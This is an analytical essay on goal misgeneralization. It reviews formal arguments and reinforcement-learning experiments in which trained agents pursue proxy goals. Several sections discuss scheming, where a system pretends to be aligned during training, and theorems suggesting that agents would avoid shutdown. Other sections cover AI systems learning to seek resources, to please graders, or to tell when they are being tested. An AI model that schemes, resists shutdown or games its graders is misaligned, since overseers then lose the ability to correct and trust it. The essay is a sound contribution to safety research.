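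Ngo and colleagues argue that small errors can matter a lot when a system searches hard for ways to exploit them. They imagine an AI that has learned two goals, honesty and making as much money as possible, where its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. Suppose that one in a thousand of the money-making strategies it considers is honest by its standard but not by ours. An AI that considers a single strategy will almost never find a case like this, but one that considers a thousand independent strategies has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. If dishonest schemes also tend to be more profitable, it will often choose them, so the same small error becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable.

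Some near misses would be dangerous without any such search. Many tasks reward a system for acquiring resources, so it might learn to value resources for their own sake. During training, this could look like ordinary diligence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any ambitious agent would acquire resources as a means to its goals, but for this system acquiring them would be the final goal.

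Other near misses look much less alarming. InstructGPT answered questions about how to commit crimes, perhaps because it had learned to be helpful in general and not only in the ways its developers intended. The answers could do real harm, but they gave the model no reason to seize power. Systems may also learn several goals at once, and Ngo and colleagues accept that, with luck, the good ones could restrain the bad ones. The honesty example is frightening mainly because the other goal is to make *as much money as possible*, which has no natural stopping point. An AI that wanted only to convince the person it was talking to, and only until the conversation ended, might tell many lies but have no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

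## Why training can teach a skill and leave the goal open

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system according to the reward its behaviour earns, regardless of the goal behind it. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. Both goals may still require the same skill, in which case training improves that skill whichever goal the system has.

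Imagine a game in which a player starts at one end of a corridor, jumps over a pit and runs to a coin at the far wall. The corridor has an empty alcove beyond the pit. The coin is worth one point, and the level ends when the player touches the coin or the wall. The corridor's length and the pit's width vary, so memorizing a sequence of moves doesn't help. A player could learn the intended goal, "reach the coin", or the proxy goal, "reach the wall".

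Suppose the player clears the pit half the time. It averages 0.5 points a level whether its goal is to reach the coin or the wall. If practice raises its success rate to 90 per cent, it averages 0.9 points with either goal. Better jumping therefore adds 0.4 points a level, but changing the goal has no effect on the score. If somebody then puts the coin in the alcove, a coin-seeker still averages 0.9 points, while a wall-seeker clears the pit just as often but runs past the coin and scores nothing.

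### Defining goal misgeneralization by behaviour

To say that the player "wants" the wall seems to require knowledge of its inner workings. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by comparing two explanations of a recorded run of behaviour, τ. On the agent explanation, the system is optimizing some reward function *R*. On the device explanation, it is following some fixed rule *d* that need not serve any purpose. Each explanation averages over its candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand (η):

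p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

A system's goal misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its runs there, p_agent is greater than p_device. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward function the system seems to be optimizing. A common choice of likelihood sets p(τ | *R*) proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), which makes runs that score well under *R* much more probable. A player that clears pits of every width and always runs to the wall looks like an agent with the wrong goal. A player that falls into the first pit or runs in circles looks more like a device, and its failure is capability misgeneralization.

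The conclusion depends partly on how likely the observer considered each explanation beforehand. An observer who already thought "run right and jump at pits" was a very likely rule might still prefer the device explanation.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A system is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. The wall-seeker qualifies if a little extra training would teach it to collect coins from alcoves. If it could never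 learn to turn a corner, Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure, but it could still meet Langosco and colleagues' definition.

Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally. This makes both easier to apply, but a system could satisfy either without having the kind of final goal the orthogonality thesis is about.

### A lemma about indistinguishable goals

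Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of the corridor problem. They treat an agent as a map that gives a policy, or way of choosing actions, for each distribution of situations it might face. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal for every one of them. Let *U* be the training objective and *Ũ* a rival goal. Two conditions matter:

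- Training is ambiguous between *U* and *Ũ* if the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution.
- *Ũ* substantially diverges from *U* if, on some distribution, every policy that is best for *Ũ* is very bad for *U*.

The lemma concerns a training method that may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If training is ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *Ũ*, the method may output an agent that pursues *Ũ* on new distributions.

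The proof uses an agent that always follows a best policy for *Ũ*. During training, that policy is also best for *U*, so the method may output this agent. On some other distribution, the agent scores very well on *Ũ* and very badly on *U*. In the corridor game, this is the agent that seeks the wall perfectly.

The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that training may output *any* such agent. It only concerns what a method may produce, not how probable each outcome is. A method with a strong enough bias towards coins could produce a coin-seeker every time, even if the coin was always at the wall in training, and the lemma would not apply to it. So the lemma, like the orthogonality thesis, supports the possibility claim but not the likelihood claim.

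The lemma is still more informative than the orthogonality thesis about trained systems, because it covers agents that have passed a particular course of training rather than every agent that could exist. It shows that correct feedback on every training example does not guarantee the intended goal. To rule out the rival goal, developers need either training situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour or a training method that favours the intended one.

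Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. Suppose developers train an AI to judge whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts as feedback. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would miss subtler bugs later, a training method that doesn't favour some capable agents over others may produce an AI that predicts the verdicts. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern the AI can learn, the reward favours the wrong goal. A further theorem shows that every robustly capable agent will then predict the engineer's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

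### Moving the coin

Developers can separate the two goals in the corridor game by sometimes putting the coin in the alcove. With a player that clears 90 per cent of pits, the average rewards are:

| Levels with the coin in the alcove | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the wall" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.882 | 0.018 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

An algorithm that always found the best possible policy would reject the wall-seeker whether 2 per cent or 20 per cent of training levels separated the goals. Real training usually stops short of the best policy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) model this by assuming that training may return any policy whose average reward is within some margin, ε, of the maximum. They prove that if the share of training levels that separate the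 goals is at most ε, at least one acceptable policy will pursue the proxy goal after deployment. With a margin of 0.05 points, the wall-seeker is acceptable at 2 per cent but not at 20 per cent.

This result also shows only what is possible, but their experiments suggest that the threshold exists in practice. They trained agents on three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a proxy. In two of the games, standard training kept producing the proxy goal until that share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, a video game much like the corridor.

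The difference in average reward can overstate how strongly training pushes the player towards the right goal, because a reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from what the player tries. Suppose a wall-seeker strays into the alcove in one of every 100 levels where it clears the pit. It will find a coin there about once in 5,000 such levels if developers move 2 per cent of the coins, and about once in 500 if they move 20 per cent. A less skilled player also loses less reward by having the wrong goal. At the 20 per cent setting, it loses 0.10 points a level when it clears only half the pits, instead of 0.18. The pressure towards the right goal is therefore weakest early in training, when the player is clumsy and its habits are forming.

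Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between a player's score and the best possible score. A wall-seeker that always clears the pit has zero regret on ordinary levels and one point of regret on levels with the coin in the alcove. An adversary that picks levels to maximize regret would show it only the alcove levels, and the wall-seeker's average reward would fall to zero. They prove that any policy within ε of the best on worst-case regret is also within ε of the best for the intended goal, on every distribution of the available levels. Existing methods only approximate this kind of training. In the experiments, they were usually better than standard training at preventing the policy from learning the proxy goal, but they could still fail when levels that separated the goals were very rare or when their estimates of regret were poor.

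The guarantee also requires that developers can create situations in which the goals lead to different behavior, and that the reward is correct in those situations. Both are easy in a maze but much harder if the proxy is "behave well while people can still correct me", because exposing that proxy requires a situation in which people have lost control. Moving the coin also rules out only one alternative goal. "Reach the coin" and "reach the nearest round yellow object" still produce the same behavior on every level where the coin is the only round yellow object.

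### From many goals to a wrong one

Many unintended goals will probably fit the training, however varied it is. According to the counting argument, a system will probably learn one of these goals because they far outnumber the intended ones.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) make this assumption explicit in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a goal drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. Any compatible goal that favours shutting down can be altered by swapping the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to another new state, one the agent could return to repeatedly. The altered goal still fits the training data, because neither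 state occurred there, but it favours carrying on if the agent cares enough about the future. If there are *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that favour either option therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent when *n* is nine.

The mathematics is sound, but the uniform draw is a large assumption, and Krakovna and Kramar list it among those that future work should test. It implies that what an agent learned about familiar states tells us nothing about how it values new ones. A network that had learned something as general as "coins are good" would violate this assumption.

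A better-known version, set out in a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, concerns scheming, another name for deceptive alignment. A schemer can score well in training with almost any long-term goal, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers the looser claim that scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it.

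### The case against counting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers by training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, and virtually all such functions get nearly all of the others wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail on new problems. But networks trained on this task do generalize to problems they haven't seen.

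Networks can also represent the bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why training finds good ones. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Many of these networks were close neighbours of the good ones that ordinary training finds.

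Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule can give different probabilities depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. "A random goal", like "a random chord", has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to pick it.

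This is a strong objection to treating the number of compatible goals as a probability, but it is weaker as evidence that training finds the intended goal. The new addition problems came from the same range as the training problems. A wall-seeker would pass the equivalent test, because it succeeds in new corridors that have the coin at the wall. Belrose and Pope also cite findings that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. These findings are more relevant, but good average performance on such sets does not show what a system would do when two particular goals require different actions.

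Belrose and Pope also argue that goals are only summaries of behaviour. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots, and in their view there is no further fact about which of the two it is aiming at. They hold that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is "aimed at the right things" in every sense that matters. But the two descriptions of the frog lead to different predictions once somebody flicks black pellets past it. Treating goals as summaries of behaviour leaves open how a trained system will behave after a distribution shift, which Belrose and Pope list among the major open questions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes several rival accounts of what drives a trained AI, all of which predict behaviour that reinforcement learning would favour. They include a desire for reward, a set of habits tied to particular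 contexts, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

### Counting in a different space

Some defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted settings of a network's parameters. Training searches through these settings, and many of them can produce the same function. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that simpler functions have more settings that produce them.

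A toy computer with 20 bits of memory shows why a general rule can be more likely than memorized answers. If a rule for addition takes 5 bits, the other 15 can hold anything, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, memory states implement the rule. If a table of memorized answers takes 15 bits, only 5 are left, so just 32 states implement that table. A state drawn at random is therefore about a thousand times more likely to contain the rule than that particular table. Many tables are possible, but the data fix most of a table's contents, so the rule can still be more likely than all the tables combined.

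Counting of this kind predicts that networks will generalize, so the addition example doesn't refute it. But the argument now depends on how much of the parameter space leads to each goal, not on how many unintended goals there are. Another commenter reasonably asks what counting still adds once simplicity determines how much weight each goal gets. The fact that most lottery tickets lose makes a particular ticket a bad bet only because every ticket has the same chance of winning.

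In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a critic argues that goals friendly to people would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless somebody built very specific information into that space. The essay's author replies that, of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs. Yet evolution produced legs many times because it doesn't choose DNA at random. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train systems.

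The counting argument seems to be a good reason not to assume that a system has the intended goal just because it scored well. But it doesn't give the probability that the goal is wrong, because that estimate would also have to account for the large amount of specific information developers put into training.

### What is known about inductive bias

So the likelihood claim depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions before others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They say goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common in realistic tasks, but even together they don't guarantee that a system learns the proxy. Shah and colleagues add that chance plays a part, since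 networks start from random parameters and two runs of the same training may end differently.

The best-supported bias is towards simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set an untrained network's parameters at random and looked at which function it computed from a string of yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer. Functions with short descriptions appeared disproportionately often, and different ways of choosing the random parameters made little difference. The bias is therefore present before the network sees any data, much as in the 20-bit computer.

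It is unclear how far this extends. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof that wide networks devote disproportionately large regions of their parameter space to functions that much narrower networks could also compute. It leaves open whether this bias favours short programs in general, and what it implies for the training algorithms engineers use. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), current explanations of why networks generalize all appeal to a preference for simpler models, but no proof connects that kind of simplicity to successful generalization.

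Any method of prediction favours simplicity in *some* language for writing descriptions, so the claim that training favours simple goals is empty unless someone measures simplicity independently. People may find "be helpful" simple because English has a word for it, but having a word for it is no evidence of how many parameters a network needs to represent it.

### Why simplicity could favour either goal

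In the corridor, the proxy of reaching the wall is plausibly a simpler goal than reaching the coin, because the agent only has to keep running and doesn't need to recognize coins. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies often to be easier to learn, either because they use simpler features or because they give more frequent signs of progress.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for when a network will give up a simple but unreliable rule for a more complicated one. They compare learning to compressing data. The total cost of a rule is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to correct its errors on all *N* training examples. A more complicated rule becomes the cheaper one when

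*N* > (extra bits to describe it) ÷ (bits it saves per example).

For example, suppose a network learns the corridor game by predicting where an expert player will run. Suppose also that the coin rule takes 60 more bits to describe than the wall rule, and that each level in which the wall rule fails takes about 10 bits to correct. If developers move 2 per cent of the coins, the coin rule saves an average of 0.2 bits per level, so its total description, including corrections, becomes shorter than the wall rule's after 300 levels. If they move 20 per cent, this happens after 30 levels. If they never move the coin, the coin rule saves nothing, and its total description remains longer however long training continues.

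Marty and colleagues tested the formula on networks that had to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more switched to shape. Across the experiments, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

They also tried the reverse case, in which the unreliable clue was the complicated one. Each picture carried a small watermark that predicted the answer very well, but a network could use it only by memorizing many arbitrary patterns. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied on the digit's shape, as intended. With much more data, they switched to the watermarks. The bias towards simplicity had favored the intended rule, but training on more data overcame that bias.

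Both cases probably have counterparts among goals. "Give answers that sound confident" may be simpler than "give true answers", in which case a bias towards simplicity would favour the proxy. But predicting an engineer's verdicts, blind spots included, may be more complicated than checking the code. Simplicity would then favour the intended goal, at least until training had included enough of the engineer's mistakes to make their pattern worth learning.

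It is harder to say whether training favours scheming. A schemer's goal could be very simple, since almost any long-term goal would do. But it also needs computation to work out that it is in training, keep track of what its overseers want and decide when to stop pretending. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. The commenter who linked simplicity to counting replies that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would already be able to plan and deceive, so the added complexity of acquiring that ability no longer counts against scheming. This answers only part of the objection, because an AI may be able to deceive and still not do so, and using the ability on every training task would take effort that an honest system could put into the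 task itself.

The measurements so far concern yes-or-no functions and features of images. They do not show whether helping a user or pleasing one is simpler for a large network to learn. Research on the biases that shape goals has barely begun. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) borrows a model of how animals learn associations and treats an agent's goals as the result of a few hidden variables that change predictably during training. It tests this idea only in a deliberately simple setting. If something similar holds for larger systems, developers could use a system's training history to estimate which of the compatible goals it is likely to learn.

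## What experiments with reinforcement learning agents show

The corridor game is a simplified version of CoinRun, one of the games in which Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization. They took their games from the Procgen suite, which generates a new layout for each level. Their agents were neural networks that received only the pixels on the screen as input and trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels and watched what the agents did without further training.

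### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues classed dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization. They also worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, which it could pick up only by accident. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them, though not much. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels made goal misgeneralization much less common, and doing so in a larger share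 of levels reduced it further.

The agents might have learned either to reach the end wall or to move right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the system also contained a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the network that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The network that chooses the moves had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward had always been for the coin. It is hard to say which of these was the system's goal.

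The second game is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. In another version, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to it. This choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agents to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between those two goals.

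In the third game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the test reversed that ratio. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. The agents had never been rewarded for picking up a key, but keys had been scarce in training, so collecting them had nearly always led to reward soon afterwards.

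### Shifts that the agent causes

Langosco and colleagues changed the levels by hand. Shah and colleagues added cases in which the situation changed in other ways, including two in which the agent itself brought about the change:

| Case | Intended goal | Learned goal | Retained capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | Visit coloured spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | Getting round obstacles, imitating another agent |
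| Monsters | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Collecting both, dodging monsters |
| Trees | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | Chopping at a chosen speed |

In the first case, the correct order for visiting the spheres changed from episode to episode. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received. During training it often had a partner bot that knew the order, and copying the bot was quicker than exploring. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new bot skilfully, was penalised repeatedly, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Other researchers had built the agent to study how agents learn from each other, not to produce this failure.

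The same agent also showed the other kind of failure. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this game usually scores 0 or 1, so incompetence lowered its score much less than competent pursuit of the wrong goal did.

In the second case, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point for each collision with a monster, and a shield would destroy the next monster to hit it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, though it still ate some apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake.

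The woodcutting agent never stopped learning. The trees in its environment grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilful, it felled nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In runs where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent cut them all down and could never recover. A proxy goal can therefore be harmless until an agent becomes good at pursuing it.

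Shah and colleagues found a milder case without reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Each of these demonstrations involves one proxy, in a setting where the researchers knew a proxy was available. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, addresses the more general problem of predicting from an agent's training what it will pursue among many unfamiliar things.

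The agents moved through mazes of eight by eight squares towards an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. They earned one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each for three million steps. Copies of each then trained for another three million steps on a second object, either red or black, which produced 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with worthless distractor objects in some of their mazes, for a total of 298.

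For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. With one new colour and two new shapes, there were 24 possible objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with every pair, for about eight million episodes in all.

Training had not taught the agents how to choose between most of these objects, so their choices could have been erratic or circular, with crosses chosen over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Brown and Young tested this by using three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent with the Elo method, which is used to rank chess players. In 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. So most of the agents' choices fitted a consistent ranking that they had not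 been trained to follow.

Several features of training helped determine this ranking. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. But the balance depended on the training object: an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. That may be why Langosco and colleagues found that colour mattered more than shape with their yellow line and gem. Although both studies used the same broad kind of network, there seems to be no general rule for whether colour or shape will matter more.

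Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. Agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued a wider range of objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists who study animal learning call this effect blocking. An animal that has already learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone added later.

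### How the predictions work

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an agent values an object by adding up values for its colour and its shape. Training on an object raises its total value to a fixed target. Each feature takes a share of the increase in proportion to its salience, which is how readily the network learns to value it. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another.

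A simplified calculation with their fitted numbers shows how blocking arises. The target is about 1.43, and the saliences are roughly 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at zero and features do not affect one another, training on a red cross gives crosses a value of 0.95 and red 0.48, while training on a red diamond gives red 0.81 and diamonds 0.63. If the red-diamond agent then trains on a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.81 because it is red, so only 0.63 is left to gain. Crosses gain 0.42, less than half the 0.95 they would have gained without the earlier training, and red rises to 1.02.

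The same calculation explains why the agent's preference for blue diamonds persists. Training on red crosses never includes a blue object or a diamond, so nothing in that training leads the agent to value them less.

Brown and Young compared the full model with one that ignored the order of the stages and one that knew only the last stage. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, again without near-ties:

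| What the model knows | Counting episodes in which the agent reached neither object | Leaving those episodes out |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| All stages, but not their order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

An agent's earlier training therefore matters a good deal, though the order of the stages adds little on average. Brown and Young calculated the percentages from the same data they used to fit the model, which could make it look more accurate than it is, but its average error rose by only about 1 per cent when they tested it on training histories they had held back. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted agents with two stages with about half the error of a uniform guess.

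These results count against the assumption in Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem that goals are drawn at random. In these mazes, much of an agent's response to new objects could be predicted from its response to familiar ones. The agents pursued new objects largely because they resembled the old ones.

It is less clear how far the method would extend. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point for each agent, and they point out that such networks are known to favour shape over colour. They could also list in advance everything an agent might come to value, because they had built every object from ten features, but nobody has such a list for a system that writes software or manages a business.

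### Finding the levels that separate the goals

Randomly placed coins and longer episodes worked because the researchers already knew which proxy the agent had learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether an automatic search could find the right levels without that knowledge. Their searches look for levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The simpler of their two methods stores these levels and replays them. The other also makes small random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited versions that have high regret.

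Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on each level. The usual estimate is the highest score any version of the agent has achieved on that level so far. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the best possible score with a program that solves each maze exactly.

In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the search methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while standard training needed about ten times that share. The editing method with the ideal estimate did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. It could also succeed when none of the original training levels did, provided its edits could create some that did.

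In the keys-and-chests game, the editing method with the ordinary estimate of the best possible score did worse than standard training because the estimate was too low. Levels with few chests offer few chances of a high score, so the agent seldom achieved one by luck. The agent therefore seemed to be doing fine on levels where it was going wrong. A search based on regret can miss a wrong goal if neither the agent nor anyone else has demonstrated success at the right one.

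Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to work better as AI improves, because a more capable system should be better at finding the levels that expose a wrong goal. That is plausible for games, where the reward stays correct even in the unusual levels the search finds.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another approach, for agents that plan by setting themselves intermediate targets. It argues that a component that learns to reject unreachable targets should reduce both goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization. Judging whether and how a target can be reached is a capability, and an agent that does it well is less likely to adopt a bad target. The dissertation calls the division between the two failures "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", but a single faulty component inside such an agent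 could cause both.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Hadshar's doubt that these agents have goals at all comes partly from Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the paper by Shah and colleagues. She told an interviewer that people use the term goal misgeneralization "maybe more as a shorthand" for systems that behave as if they had the wrong goal.

Researchers sometimes use this shorthand very loosely. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method for training agents whose policies are decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. One agent learned to cross a small grid with lava in it. During training, the lava never moved and the goal was always in the top right corner. The agent's tree contained little more than two rules: keep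 an empty square on the left, which amounts to following the wall, and don't step into lava. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. After retraining on randomized levels, it solved them.

Marton and colleagues present this as a case of goal misgeneralization, and Marton (2026) repeats the case study under the same label in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. But Langosco and colleagues count an agent that gets stuck in CoinRun as a failure of capability, and Shah and colleagues say the same of their agent with the upside-down view. The SYMPOL agent had no skill at reaching places that it could use to pursue the wrong goal. Describing its goal as following walls would make every fixed rule count as a goal.

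The case does show that a readable policy is useful, because Marton and colleagues could see what the agent had failed to learn before they tested it on any new levels. With an ordinary neural network, researchers usually have to infer this from the agent's behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues tried to make that inference precise with the formal test that compares a goal-directed explanation of a path with a fixed-rule explanation. They ran it on paths they had scripted on a grid. The test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path heading efficiently for the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for a path that mostly wandered at random. So the test can separate the two failures when the only possible goals are squares on a grid. They concede that in large environments it is hard to specify beforehand which goals are plausible, and that the computation soon becomes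 intractable.

Some of the published cases are weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization than others. The woodcutting agent may have had a good goal, reward over the long run, and not yet have learned how slowly a thin forest regrows. Its failure would then be a lack of capability. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that an agent could quickly learn the intended task, yet this agent took a long time to learn restraint. The sphere-visiting agent is a more convincing case. It reached its unintended goal efficiently, and it had the skills for the intended task, since during training it had often remembered the correct order and finished the route after its partner disappeared.

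Brown and Young have the best evidence of something like a goal, because their agents showed a consistent ranking over hundreds of new choices, which is hard to explain as a memorized route. The agents would probably also pass Armstrong's behavioural test for having a goal. But a network could produce the same ranking by steering towards whatever looks most like the image that earned reward in training. Ngo and colleagues reserve the word "goal" for systems that choose actions by predicting their outcomes, and none of these experiments shows that the agents choose actions this way.

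### What follows for the three claims

The sphere-visiting agent establishes the possibility claim at its own level of ability, since it competently did the opposite of what its designers wanted even though its feedback had been correct. But the only harm was a low score, and for more capable systems the experiments are only an example to extrapolate from.

The evidence is mixed on the claim that training does not automatically correct a bad goal. An agent that preferred blue diamonds largely kept that preference through three million steps of training on red crosses, because the preference did not lower its reward. The woodcutting agent lost nearly all its reward by cutting too many trees, and further training eventually stopped the overcutting, except where the trees were permanently gone. These results suggest that training corrects a bad goal if the goal lowers the reward during training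 and the agent can try again.

These experiments provide no evidence about whether an intelligent agent would correct itself by reflection. The sphere-visiting agent kept following its partner even though it could observe its penalties, but it did not consider its goal and decide to keep it. Its partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to learn that a penalty was a reason to stop following.

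The experiments give the least support to the claim that goal misgeneralization is likely. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display it, and that these examples are therefore weak evidence of how common it is. Most of the other researchers also made a proxy available from the start, then measured how much contrary evidence was needed to remove it. Estimating a probability for a real system from these measurements would require knowing how often its training separates the intended goal from each plausible proxy. Shah and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which researchers vary features that stayed fixed during training, one at a time, and count how many lead to a wrong goal. Brown and Young's work comes closest to this, but in a setting with only ten features.

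General systems also differ from these agents in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Apart from Gopher, the agents learned only from a single game and had no way of telling that people care about coins more than walls. A system first trained on human writing has a lot of information about what people want, which may make the intended goal easier to learn. But it could also learn many more proxies, such as pleasing whoever grades its answers, and it may be able to tell when it is being tested.

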